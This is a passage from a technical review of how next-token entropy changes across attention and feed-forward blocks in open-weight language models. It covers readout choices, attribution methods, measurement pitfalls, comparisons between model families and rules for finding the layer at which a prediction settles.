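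The two values for a layer don't sum to that layer's own entropy change, so they can't show how much of the change came from attention and how much from the feed-forward block. There is also a mismatch in the comparison, because the input has been normalised and the write has not. With the direct readout, entropy depends on length. A short write has small logits, and if their standard deviation across the vocabulary is a small number $\sigma$, its entropy is approximately

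$$H(w)\approx \ln|V|-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}.$$

At $\sigma=0.5$ this is only 0.125 nats below the maximum, whichever tokens the write favours. A block with short writes will therefore appear to expand exploration almost regardless of how it changes the prediction. Lengthening the write can reverse the sign of the apparent entropy change. In the first example, lengthening the write to 3, 0 and 0 lowers its entropy to 0.367, so the comparison shows a fall of 0.158 instead of a rise of 0.451, although the write still favours the same token.

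Researchers can still use the comparison to check whether a block's output, taken alone, is more or less concentrated than its input. But they would need to normalise both vectors in the same way, and they couldn't infer from the result whether the running prediction became more certain.

In *TriLens*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) avoid the mismatch by applying the model's final normalisation to every vector they decode. They record three entropies per layer, for the attention write, the feed-forward write and the residual stream after both, which gives 84 numbers per position for the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B. They use these entropies to detect wrong answers and don't subtract one from another.

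Reading each block's write separately can show that two blocks push in opposite directions and partly cancel in the stream, which reading the stream alone would hide. The distribution read from a single write shows which tokens that write promotes and is not a next-token prediction.

Normalising a write removes its size. A write and a copy 1,000 times smaller get the same entropy, even though the larger one may determine the prediction and the smaller one may have almost no effect. Reporting the write's length relative to the residual stream's would restore the missing information. Entropy also doesn't show which tokens a write favours, so an attention write and a feed-forward write can have equally low entropy whether they support the same answer or different ones.

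### The first-order estimate

Calculus gives a way to credit many small writes at once. *CE-GPPO* (2025) sets out the derivation for reinforcement learning, where training changes the logits a little at each step, and the same algebra applies when a block's write changes them. It begins with the effect of logit $j$ on each softmax probability:

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j}=p_i\,(\mathbf{1}_{i=j}-p_j)$$

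The symbol $\mathbf{1}_{i=j}$ is 1 when $i$ and $j$ are the same token and 0 otherwise. Substituting this into the derivative of $H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$ gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_j}=-p_j\,(\ln p_j+H).$$

The average of $\ln p$ is $-H$, so the bracket is the amount by which a token's log-probability exceeds the average. Multiplying by the logit changes $\Delta z_j$ and summing over tokens gives a covariance:

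$$\Delta H\approx-\sum_j p_j(\ln p_j+H)\,\Delta z_j=-\mathrm{Cov}_p(\ln p,\,\Delta z)$$

The subscript $p$ means that each token is weighted by its probability. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, credit the covariance result to Cui and colleagues (2025) and prove that it holds exactly for the rate of change when the logits move continuously. It is approximate for a whole step only because it treats that rate as constant during the step.

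According to the formula, a small increase in a token's logit lowers the entropy if the token's probability is above $\exp(-H)$ and raises it if the probability is below that. In the example, the threshold is 0.59 and the leading token has probability 0.844, so raising its logit lowers the entropy. The estimated change in entropy is $-0.844\times(-0.170+0.524)=-0.299$.

Entropy actually falls by 0.250 because the effect weakens as the leading token's probability approaches 1. By the end of the write, the rate has dropped to 0.195 per unit of logit. Averaging the rate over the whole write gives exactly 0.250.

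For large writes, the first-order estimate can have the wrong sign. Suppose a write adds 4 to the second logit, changing the logits from 3, 1 and 0 to 3, 5 and 0. The estimate is a rise of 0.75 nats, because the second token starts out much less likely than the first. But the full write makes the second token dominant, so entropy falls by 0.12 nats.

The main advantage of the formula is that it requires little computation even when there are many components. The derivative of the entropy with respect to the residual vector is a single vector, and the estimate for each write is the dot product of the write with that vector. A researcher can score thousands of neurons this way without computing a separate distribution for each.

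### The cost of fixing the normalisation factor

Estimates made at the same state add up whenever the logit changes do. For writes of realistic size, this requires the final normalisation to divide by a constant. With that constant fixed at $r$, a write changes the logits by

$$\Delta z=\frac{1}{r}\,W_U(g\odot w),$$

where $g$ holds the learned gains and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Doubling the write doubles $\Delta z$, and the changes from two writes add.

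In the actual model, $r$ depends on the whole vector, so, as *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) explains, each component's output rescales the contributions of all the others. Removing a component usually shortens the vector, so the normalisation amplifies what remains and partly hides the effect of the removal. The paper holds $r$ fixed when computing gradients to measure each component's direct contribution without this compensation.

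Fixing the RMSNorm factor is reasonable for finding out which token a component supports. It is riskier for entropy, which depends on the overall scale of the logits. Suppose a write equals one tenth of the stream it joins. RMSNorm cancels the extra length, so the prediction stays the same. If the factor is fixed, every logit grows by 10 per cent, and the first-order estimate for the example state is that entropy falls by 0.07 nats. The error would be systematic in Qwen3, where attention writes tend to point partly along the stream. Fixing the factor would also miss the effect of neurons that change the model's confidence by lengthening the stream vector.

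Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error that using the stored normalisation factor causes in individual logits. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, they used the stored factor to estimate the head's contribution to the logit of the correct next token. They then calculated the true direct effect by subtracting the head's output from the final residual vector and running the normalisation again. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average error was 49 per cent of the average size of the true effect (95 per cent confidence interval: 30 to 66 per cent).

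They also fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 in which a constant replaces each normalisation factor. The error fell to zero in the small version, as it must when the last step is linear. On filtered text from the Pile, a large training dataset for language models, the loss of these versions was 0.03 to 0.1 higher than that of the best comparison model.

These errors concern one logit, so they don't translate directly into nats of entropy, but they show that a fixed factor can introduce errors about as large as the effects under study. Even without the normalisation, entropy changes wouldn't be additive, because entropy is a nonlinear function of the logits.

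### When the order of the writes matters

The stepwise change depends on what is already in the stream. The earlier state had logits 3, 1 and 0. If write A adds 1 to the first logit and write B adds 4 to the second, the logits become 4, 5 and 0 and the entropy rises by 0.09 nats, whichever write comes first.

| Write | Change if added first | Change if added second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: +1 to the first logit | −0.25 | +0.21 | −0.02 |
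| B: +4 to the second logit | −0.12 | +0.34 | +0.11 |

When write A comes first, it lowers the entropy because it strengthens the most likely token. If write B has already made the second token the most likely, A adds the same vector but raises the entropy, because the token it strengthens is now only the second most likely.

The last column contains the Shapley values, which come from a game theory method for dividing a joint reward among players. Each player's share is the amount it adds to the reward when it joins, averaged over all possible orders in which the players could join. *Gnothi Seauton* (2024) lists the four properties of this division: the shares sum to the total reward, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player that never changes the reward gets nothing, and if the reward is the sum of two parts, each player's share is the sum of its shares of those parts.

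Averaging over orders can still hide a write's effect. The share for write A is nearly zero, although A changes the entropy by more than 0.2 nats in either order. Reports of Shapley values should therefore include the spread of the entropy changes across orders.

With 72 writes there are about $6\times10^{103}$ orders, so a full calculation is impossible. Researchers instead sample orders at random. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) describes this procedure for input words. It starts from a baseline, adds the words one at a time in random order, records each change in the output, and averages the changes over several orders. The paper uses 25 sampled orders, the default in the attribution library Captum. For the writes in Qwen3-4B, 25 orders would take about 1,800 readings per token position, compared with 73 for the stepwise changes.

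Shuffling recorded writes has two problems more serious than the compute it requires. First, a transformer adds its writes in a fixed order, and each block computes its write from what is already there. Shuffling changes the order of addition but not the computation that produced the writes. Second, it creates states that the model never visits, such as the embedding plus only the write from layer 30, and there is little reason to trust a readout on such vectors.

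Order averaging makes most sense within one layer. In Pythia, a layer's attention and feed-forward blocks both read the same input, and the model adds their outputs together. The blocks therefore have no natural order, and no block reads the state after attention alone. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* gives separate attention and feed-forward effects for two models, one of which is Pythia-2.8B. In that model, the division between the blocks partly reflects the choice to count attention first.

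Averaging the two orders takes only one extra reading per layer, taken after adding the feed-forward write to the stream without the attention write. Qwen3-4B therefore needs 109 readings instead of 73. The averaged changes still sum to the total change. If a block's change has the same sign in both orders, then whether the block raises or lowers entropy doesn't depend on the order. Papamichalis and Ruane use the same kind of two-order average to split an entropy change between connective words such as "wait" and the content of the text.

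### An explicit remainder

Any additive account of a curved function leaves a remainder. In the first example, the first-order estimate is a fall of 0.30 and the true change is a fall of 0.25, so the remainder is +0.05. For writes A and B together, the estimates sum to a rise of 0.45 but the true rise is 0.09, so the remainder is −0.37, which is larger in magnitude than the true change. Reporting only the estimates would hide this remainder.

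Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, build the remainder into the method. A jet is a Taylor expansion cut off after a chosen number of terms. Their method, Jet Expansions, picks a set of vectors to expand around, approximates the rest of the network near each one, and combines the results using weights that sum to one:

$$f(x)=\sum_{e} e(x,w)+\delta(x,w)$$

Here, $f(x)$ is the model's vector of logits, each $e$ is one path through the network, and $w$ stands for the weights rather than a block's write. The term $\delta$ is defined as whatever the paths leave out, so the equation is always exact.

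The logit lens is the simplest case, an expansion around one intermediate state that keeps only the constant term. Everything later layers do goes into the remainder. Chen and colleagues also expand around each layer's own output, which gives a separate set of logits per layer. At the lowest order, these logits are the same kind of reading that TriLens takes from single writes, but the expansion also has weights for combining the layers and a remainder for what the combination leaves out.

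In one example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, Chen and colleagues chose the weights to make the remainder small. The combined logits had a cosine similarity of 0.993 with the model's own and picked the same top token at every position. This is limited evidence that the entropies are also close, because entropy depends on the scale of the logits, which cosine similarity ignores.

More terms don't guarantee a smaller remainder, because the user chooses the vectors to expand around and they may be far from the actual state. Different choices also give different valid expansions of the same model, and Chen and colleagues leave the connection to Shapley values for future work. Their expansion therefore doesn't determine how much credit each block should get, but it does make the remainder explicit. Any first-order study of entropy can also show its remainder by reporting the true change beside the sum of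 its estimates.

### Taking the measurements

Computing the stepwise change requires the residual stream before the first block, between the two blocks of every layer, and after every layer. Researchers capture these vectors with hooks, small functions that run whenever the model reaches a chosen point. Module names differ between model families, so *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) provides a common interface for more than 50 model variants. When it loads a model, it also tests that outputs have the expected shapes and that interventions change the result.

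These tests are useful because hook errors often produce plausible numbers. From version 4.54 of Hugging Face's transformers library, Qwen and Llama layers began returning a tensor (an array of numbers) instead of a tuple containing one. Code that takes the first element of the output used to get the whole tensor, but now gets only the values for the first text in the batch. Dumas reports that this silently broke many experiments.

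Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalise the output of a block's module before adding it to the residual stream, so the vector the block adds (its write) can differ from the module's output. In any model, the write equals the stream after the block minus the stream before it, up to rounding.

The model can write the text, or the researcher can supply it. Tan and colleagues analysed the model's own answers to problems from the MATH test set. A model's own text shows how it behaves in use, but two models will write different texts, so a difference in entropy may come from the text rather than the blocks. Supplying the same text to both removes that problem, which is why Papamichalis and Ruane use a fixed set of texts when they attribute entropy changes between training checkpoints. However, some of the supplied text may be unlike anything the models would write. In either case, a single forward pass over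 the finished text gives the vectors at every position.

The model predicts each token at the position before it, so an average over the generated tokens should start at the last prompt position and leave out the position of the last generated token. It should also leave out the first token of the text, whose very large residual vector makes it unrepresentative. Researchers should calculate the entropy at each remaining position and then average the entropies. Averaging the distributions first would mix uncertainty at each position with differences between positions.

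Entropy changes are easiest to compare as absolute differences in nats. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* divides each change in effective rank by its value before the block, but this works poorly for entropy, which is often close to zero. A fall from 0.02 to 0.01 nats would count as a 50 per cent drop, the same as a fall from 8 to 4, and the relative changes would not sum to the total change in entropy.

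Rounding alone can also create small entropy changes. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so the unembedding and softmax should run in at least 32-bit precision.

The mean entropy change can misrepresent what a block does at most positions. If a block lowers the entropy by 0.02 nats at nine positions out of ten and raises it by 0.40 nats at the tenth, the mean change is a rise of 0.022 nats. Reports should include the median, the quartiles, the share of positions where the entropy rises, and a confidence interval for the mean.

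*How Language Models Compress and Compare* reports that, at the depth it calls the bottleneck, attention raises effective rank by 5.4 per cent on average (95 per cent interval 1.3 to 10.6) and the feed-forward block lowers it by 6.6 per cent (1.7 to 12.9). Each block's change has the same sign in all six combinations of model and dataset, but its size is uncertain, which is why the interval is useful. For entropy, the interval should come from resampling whole texts, because neighbouring tokens are not independent.

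One check for coding errors is that the entropy at the last reading should equal the entropy of the model's actual output at every position. The check fails if the script normalises the last vector twice, an easy mistake because Hugging Face's Llama and Qwen models return the last hidden state already normalised. It also fails for Gemma 2 if the script leaves out the function that keeps the logits between −30 and 30. With the direct readout, the two entropies differ by design, so a mismatch does not indicate a coding error.

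The second check is that the stepwise changes sum to the final entropy minus the initial entropy. If the script computes the changes from a single list of readings, they always will, so the check can't detect errors. The check is useful when one hook records the stream after each block and a separate hook records it before the next block, because a skipped or misaligned state will then make the sum wrong.

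None of this needs much computing time. Tan and colleagues needed 209 seconds for Qwen3-4B, which was 0.44 per cent of the time they spent on reinforcement learning for the same model. Each readout multiplies a vector of 2,560 numbers by an unembedding matrix with 151,936 rows, so 73 readouts take about seven times as many multiplications as the forward pass. Storing all 73 distributions in 32-bit precision would take about 44 megabytes per position, so the script should compute each entropy as it goes and keep only that number.

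## What the measurements show in different model families

Most of the evidence on how next-token entropy changes inside open-weight models comes from two studies. Tan and colleagues measured entropy separately for attention and feed-forward blocks while models solved maths problems. *Entropy-Lens* measures it for whole layers in 12 models and compares their entropy profiles. Both studies find that entropy changes in similar ways in models from the same family, and that Llama's entropy drops late in the stack. Their results differ for Llama's early layers, probably because they use different readouts.

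### Block readings on maths answers

Tan and colleagues used twelve models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. The models answered problems from the MATH test set, and Qwen3 ran with its thinking phase switched off. Each reported entropy is an average over all the tokens the model generated.

In the residual stream, entropy starts high in every model and ends near zero, but it falls at different depths. Llama's entropy stays high until the last three layers and then collapses. In the Qwen models it falls gradually through the stack, and in DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base it falls mostly in the middle layers.

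Tan and colleagues use the isolated-write comparison for single blocks. It is positive when a block's write, read alone, has higher entropy than the block's normalised input, and its sign depends on the model family.

| Model | Attention change | Feed-forward change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Positive throughout | Positive in layers 1–6, near zero in 7–26, negative in 27–36 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Negative throughout | The same three stages, less consistently |
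| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | Weakly positive | Positive in almost every layer, negative only at the last |

In DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, the feed-forward change is consistently negative, most clearly in the middle layers. The 4B, 8B and 14B versions of Qwen3 share one pattern. Tan and colleagues also report that the patterns stay stable on other tasks, citing GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

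The two Qwen generations also differ in the cosine between the attention output and the residual stream it is added to. This cosine is consistently positive in Qwen3 and closer to zero in Qwen2.5. Feed-forward outputs are nearly perpendicular to the stream in the lower layers, point against it in the middle layers and point along it near the top.

Tan and colleagues call the three feed-forward stages exploration, integration and convergence. In their interpretation, the lower layers widen the search, the middle layers bring in stored knowledge, and the upper layers settle on a prediction. They compare the sequence to the way people reason in stages and suggest it may help explain why Qwen3 learns efficiently in post-training, the training that follows pre-training on large amounts of text.

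### How well the three labels fit

The entropy changes measured for individual blocks don't match those in the residual stream. In layers 7 to 26 of Qwen3-4B, attention changes are positive and feed-forward changes are near zero, which would imply that the running prediction's entropy rises, but Tan and colleagues find that it falls gradually. In Llama, the running prediction's entropy drops sharply over the last three layers, yet the feed-forward change turns negative only in the final layer and the attention change stays weakly positive. The signs apply to each block's output taken alone, so they can't show which blocks widened or narrowed the choice of next token.

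The length of the writes could produce all three stages by itself, because a short write has high entropy whichever tokens it favours. If the logits are normally distributed and the vocabulary is large, the isolated-write comparison gives

$$\Delta H \approx \frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{in}}^2-\sigma_w^2}{2},$$

where $\sigma_{\mathrm{in}}$ is the standard deviation of the logits read from the block's normalised input and $\sigma_w$ is that of the logits read from its write. Say that $\sigma_{\mathrm{in}}$ stays at 2 while the writes get longer with depth, so that $\sigma_w$ goes from 1 to 2 to 3. The change then goes from +1.5 nats to zero to −2.5 nats. This is the sequence that Tan and colleagues call exploration, integration and convergence, although the writes could favour the same tokens throughout.

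The calculation doesn't prove that length caused the pattern in Qwen3. A twenty-layer stretch near zero would require the two spreads to stay close to each other throughout, or both to be small. Rescaling every write to a common length before reading it would show how much of the pattern remains.

The cosines don't support the word "exploration" either. Tan and colleagues regard the positive cosines of Qwen3's attention writes as consistent with a wider search, but the part of a write that points along the stream only scales up the existing logits. This lowers the entropy under the direct readout and leaves it unchanged under a readout with RMSNorm. The rest of the write could still spread probability over more tokens. With a cosine of 0.2, for example, 96 per cent of the write's squared length lies in other directions. The near-zero cosines in the lower feed-forward layers are weak evidence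 of new content, because unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

The label "integration" is based on an entropy change near zero and on earlier research that describes feed-forward blocks as stores of facts. A change near zero shows only that the write and the input have similar entropies. In these middle layers the writes point against the residual stream, so the blocks are altering it even where the two entropies are similar. To show that the blocks retrieve knowledge, researchers would need to identify the facts in the writes and test whether the model can still use those facts without the writes.

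The name "Convergence" fits best, because the stream's own entropy is falling in the same layers. The wider claim about post-training is more doubtful. Tan and colleagues count DeepSeek-Math among the models that absorb knowledge well in post-training, but DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base lacks the three stages, so by their own account a model doesn't need those stages to absorb knowledge well. They also compare only a handful of families, which differ in training data and vocabulary as well as in entropy. The comparison with human reasoning is an analogy, since the study didn't measure people.

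### Counting candidates layer by layer

*Entropy-Lens* measures how the entropy of the running prediction, decoded from the stream with the logit lens, changes from one layer to the next. It calls a rise "expansion" and a fall "pruning", meaning that the model adds or removes candidates for the next token. These names need checking, because entropy can also change when probability moves among thousands of very unlikely tokens.

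For the check, the researchers defined a layer's candidates as the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities sum to at least 0.6. They then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare changes in entropy with changes in the number of candidates. The correlation equals 1 when the two lists of changes have the same order.

| Model | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.83 |
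| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.85 |

Neighbouring layers also shared many of their candidates. "Expansion" and "pruning" would be the wrong words if every candidate changed from one layer to the next, which could happen even if the number of candidates stayed the same.

The correlations are high but seem to come from very little text. The appendix gives only one prompt for them, which asks whether Claude Shannon was born in an even or an odd year. The test also leaves out GPT and Qwen, two of the four families in the main comparison. It can't validate the readout either, because the entropy and the number of candidates are computed from the same distribution, so both will be wrong if the logit lens is inaccurate at a layer.

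Individual changes in entropy can still be misleading, because a long tail of unlikely tokens can raise entropy by more than a nat without adding a candidate under the 0.6 rule.

The exact entropy formula matters less. The researchers repeated part of the analysis with Rényi entropy,

$$H_\alpha=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\ln\sum_i p_i^\alpha,$$

which approaches Shannon entropy as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Smaller values of $\alpha$ give more weight to unlikely tokens and larger values give more to the leading ones. The profiles kept their structure for $\alpha$ between about 0.5 and 20. Above and below that range, profiles from different texts became hard to tell apart.

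### Families, sizes and tasks

*Entropy-Lens* compares 12 models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 100 million to 9 billion parameters. It gives each model a blank prompt and averages the model's entropy profile over 32 generated tokens. In GPT models, entropy starts high and falls gradually. In Llama models, it starts low, rises to a long plateau and falls at the end. Within a family, the profiles of small and large models line up when plotted against relative depth.

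On a two-dimensional map of the profiles, models group by family. The researchers also used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each profile according to the three most similar ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 98 per cent for identifying the family and 96 per cent for sorting the same profiles into four size classes. The profiles therefore also contain a good deal of information about size, although the paper describes them as clustering by family rather than by size.

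Both scores may overstate how general the patterns are. The researchers split the profiles at random into training and test halves, so profiles from one model can appear in both. With only 12 models, the classifier may be recognising each model and assigning it the right family or size. A harder test would be to hold out every profile from one model and have the classifier predict that model's family.

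The profiles also vary with the task. The researchers gave six models short children's stories and asked them to continue the story, count its words, or name its subject or main idea. Each task had 800 prompts. In some, the instruction came after the story, and in others the story's words were shuffled, which makes it harder to separate the tasks by surface wording.

A nearest-neighbour classifier distinguished the three tasks with an AUC of 95 to 98 per cent. The AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random example of one task above a random example of another, so guessing gives 50 per cent. In a separate run on Gemma-2-2B, the researchers tested how much the classifier's performance depended on having the whole profile.

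| Layers used | AUC (per cent) |
|---|---|
| First only | 68 |
| Middle only | 79 |
| Last only | 77 |
| First, middle and last | 86 |
| All | 90 |

The intermediate layers thus contain information about the task that the output entropy lacks. This information may reflect the kind of text produced rather than a separate internal procedure for each task. Counting words produces a short answer with a number in it, while continuing a story produces narrative prose, and these differ in entropy whatever the instruction. The same problem affects a second experiment, in which the profiles separated poems, scientific pieces and chat logs with an AUC of about 97 to 99 per cent. Measuring the profiles on identical text after each instruction would separate the effect of the task from that of the output.

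### The disagreement over Llama's early layers

Tan and colleagues find high entropy in the early layers of every model and conclude that Llama explores little. *Entropy-Lens* instead finds low entropy in Llama's early layers, followed by a large expansion. Both papers measure entropy from the residual stream after whole layers, so this disagreement can't come from their different ways of measuring a single block.

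The readout can account for a disagreement of this size. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so its maximum entropy is 11.76 nats. Suppose an early vector, once normalised, gives one token a logit 20 higher than all the others, which are equal. The entropy is then about 0.006 nats. If the vector was only a tenth as long before normalisation, the direct readout gives a gap of 2. The leading token then has a probability of 0.006 per cent, and the entropy equals the maximum to two decimal places.

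Tan and colleagues use the direct readout, leaving out the final normalisation because of instability. Residual vectors are usually shortest in the early layers, and this readout doesn't rescale them. The sample script in *Entropy-Lens* does apply the final normalisation, although the paper's formula doesn't show it. In Llama, the instability Tan and colleagues saw may have been the same pattern that *Entropy-Lens* reports, in which entropy starts low and rises in later layers.

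If Llama's early entropy is low, the logit lens may simply be returning the current token with high confidence, which wouldn't mean that the model has already narrowed down the next one. In the first layers, the residual vector is still close to the current token's embedding, and some models, including Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, use the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding. Belrose and colleagues often saw the current token ranked first in BLOOM and OPT-125M. If this also happens in Llama, the later rise in entropy would reflect the vector moving away from the current token, not a wider set of likely next tokens. Sharing the matrix can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 also shares it and *Entropy-Lens* finds high early entropy in GPT models. Listing the top token at each early layer would show whether it is the current one.

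The prompts also differ, but this probably matters less. A blank prompt still needs at least one token, normally a start-of-text marker, and the vector at that position is unrepresentative. However, that position is only one of the 32 averaged, so it can shift the result by at most 0.37 nats. In the task experiment on Gemma-2-2B, the first layer was also the least informative about the task, which suggests that early readings depend less on the text than later ones.

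Inputs other than ordinary text can have a large effect on entropy across layers. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) examines a fine-tuned 12-layer GPT-2 with Coconut, a method that feeds the model's last residual vector back in as its next input in place of a token. At these positions, the logit-lens entropy was low in every layer, while at positions with written-out reasoning it was high in the early layers and fell by layers 8 to 9. A likely reason is that the recycled vector already has the form that the unembedding normally receives. Low entropy in the early layers can therefore reflect the type of input vector, before the blocks have changed it much.

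The low start may not apply to all Llama models. An appendix to *Entropy-Lens* describes image classifiers whose entropy starts high and falls mostly in the final layers, and compares them to larger Llama models. That description agrees with Tan and colleagues but is hard to reconcile with the low start in the main text.

Both papers use Llama-3.2-3B, so applying both readouts to the same vectors from that model would resolve most of this disagreement with little work. For now, neither result shows how many next tokens have substantial probability in Llama's early layers. The fall in uncertainty in the late layers is better established, because it appears under both readouts.

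### Later training and newer models

Tan and colleagues conclude that a model's entropy pattern comes mainly from its architecture and initial pre-training, because further training barely changed it. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-4B with its base model. They also looked at OctoThinker, a pair of Llama models with additional pre-training.

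Meng, Xie and Chen (2026) report a much larger effect in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*. On maths problems, the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell below 2.5 nats by layer 10. In a version trained further with reinforcement learning, it stayed above 5 nats until layers 15 to 20. DeepSeek-Math-7B showed the same contrast. The comparison also includes Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which is far larger than the other models discussed here.

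The two studies agree that the base version of DeepSeek-Math-7B narrows its predictions well before its last layer. The readout probably doesn't explain their disagreement, because both studies define it without the final normalisation. But the studies compare different things. Tan and colleagues look at the pattern of rises and falls in entropy, which can stay the same while the level shifts by several nats. Their second version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was also trained on written answers, whereas the one Meng and colleagues used was trained by reinforcement learning.

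Differences in the text or in the length of the residual vectors could also contribute. A model writes different solutions after training, so if each version read its own answers, the text changed along with the weights. With the direct readout, training that shortened the residual vectors would also raise the entropy without adding any candidates. Running both versions on the same text and recording the vector lengths would test both possibilities.

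The claim that later training changes little is best supported for the signs of the block changes. Two versions of one architecture differ by more than 2.5 nats at layer 10, so their entropy profiles are not the same. The family differences in *Entropy-Lens* may therefore reflect training as well as architecture, because models from one family share much of both. The paper lists the causes of these differences as an open question.

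Existing data could partly replicate the block readings. Yang and colleagues recorded the entropy of every attention write and of the stream after every layer in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, applying the final normalisation each time. The stream after one layer is the input to the next attention block, so subtracting one entropy from the other would repeat the attention comparison without the effect of length. If the result for attention were still positive in Llama and negative in Qwen2.5, the difference between the families would be much more convincing. The feed-forward comparison would need one more reading per layer, between the two blocks.

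*Entropy-Lens* doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, which may behave differently. In these models, each layer has many feed-forward networks, and each token passes through only a few of them. Many of the largest open-weight models now use this design. Their feed-forward writes depend on which networks the model selects for each token, so an average over tokens could combine quite different effects.

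### Effective rank

*How Language Models Compress and Compare* reports that attention raises effective rank and the feed-forward block lowers it in both Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two blocks therefore seem to have clearly separate roles, which the entropy readings do not show. These measurements come from the depth at which effective rank is lowest. In Qwen2.5-7B, that is around the fourth of 28 layers, while the model's intermediate readouts are most often correct at around layer 21.

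Like matrix entropy, effective rank describes all the positions in a prompt together. It is the exponential of the matrix entropy, computed after subtracting the prompt's average residual vector from the vector at each position. The effective rank is 1 if the vectors differ along a single direction, and $k$ if they vary equally along $k$ directions.

Effective rank therefore counts directions, whereas the effective number of candidates counts tokens. Suppose that a block adds the same vector to every position. Subtracting the average removes that vector completely, so the effective rank doesn't change. But if the vector is long and strongly favours "the", the model predicts "the" with near certainty at every position, so predictive entropy can fall sharply while the rank stays the same.

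The two kinds of measurement can also move in opposite directions. Attention raises effective rank in Qwen2.5-7B, but Tan and colleagues find that it lowers next-token entropy in every layer of the closely related Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) reports that matrix entropy in a version of Qwen3-4B starts high, drops and then rises to a peak at layer 28 of 36, about where Tan and colleagues find that feed-forward blocks start to lower next-token entropy. These results are compatible because the vectors can spread apart as each position becomes certain of a different next token, which lowers the entropy at every position.

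Effective rank also varies by family. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it peaks in the early layers of Qwen models but is close to its minimum from the first layers onwards in Llama and Mistral. The low rank in Llama resembles the low early entropy that *Entropy-Lens* finds there, but doesn't confirm it. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that one extremely long vector at the first token can push such a measure to its minimum, whatever the model predicts at the other positions.

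The same vector could explain part of the low point in rank in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*. To check the effect of vector length, the paper repeats the analysis after subtracting the average and rescaling the vector at each position to a common length. In 91 per cent of cases, the rank was still lowest at a layer between the first and last measured.

However, this variant doesn't remove the first token's influence. If the first of 100 vectors is 1,000 times as long as the rest, the average vector is about 10 times as long as an ordinary one. Subtracting this average leaves about 99 per cent of the squared length at every other position along the first token's direction, and rescaling doesn't change that. Leaving out the first token before taking the average would be a better control, and would also show whether the feed-forward block lowers the rank across the whole prompt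 or mainly by lengthening the vector at the first position.

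## Finding the depth at which a prediction settles

An entropy profile gives one number per layer. To say that a prediction settles at layer 20, researchers need a rule that picks one layer from the profile or from the distributions used to compute it. Published studies use several such rules, which can give different layers for the same token.

### One prediction, several settling depths

Suppose a six-layer model with a three-token vocabulary completes "The capital of France is". The table gives an invented distribution for each layer, its entropy, and two measures of its distance from the final output.

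| Layer | "the" | "Lyon" | "Paris" | Entropy (nats) | KL divergence (nats) | Jensen–Shannon divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.11 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 3.72 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

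The simplest rule is to take the first layer where entropy falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 nats, that is layer 2, where "the" has a probability of 96 per cent and "Paris" only 2 per cent. Entropy there is almost as low as at the final layer, because it doesn't depend on which token is most likely. If entropy must also stay below 0.5 nats in all later layers, the rule gives layer 6.

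Another rule follows the top token. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) adopts the term "saturation layer" for the layer after which the top token no longer changes:

$$l^*=\min\{\,l:\ \mathrm{top}(p_{l'})=\mathrm{top}(p_L)\ \text{for all } l'\ge l\,\}$$

In the example, the prediction settles at layer 4. The paper extends the definition to the second-ranked token, the third-ranked and so on. In one of its own examples, the top token "toy" is fixed at layer 44, the second-ranked "ball" at 45 and the third-ranked "ribbon" at 46. The rule doesn't take margins into account, so "Paris" counts as settled at layer 4 even though it leads "Lyon" by only 0.50 to 0.45.

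A third rule measures the distance between a layer's distribution and the final one. KL divergence has no upper limit, and it becomes very large when a layer gives almost no probability to the token that eventually wins. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p,q)=H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)-\frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}$$

This divergence is symmetric and never exceeds 1 bit. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) count a token as settled once it falls to 0.5. Their unit is presumably the bit, because they also tried a threshold of 0.75, and the maximum in nats is about 0.69.

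A threshold of 0.5 bits picks layer 3 in the example, where "Lyon" is still ahead. This happens because the threshold is loose. If the final output is certain of one token and an earlier layer gives that token probability $q$, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}=h\!\left(\frac{1+q}{2}\right)-\frac{h(q)}{2},$$

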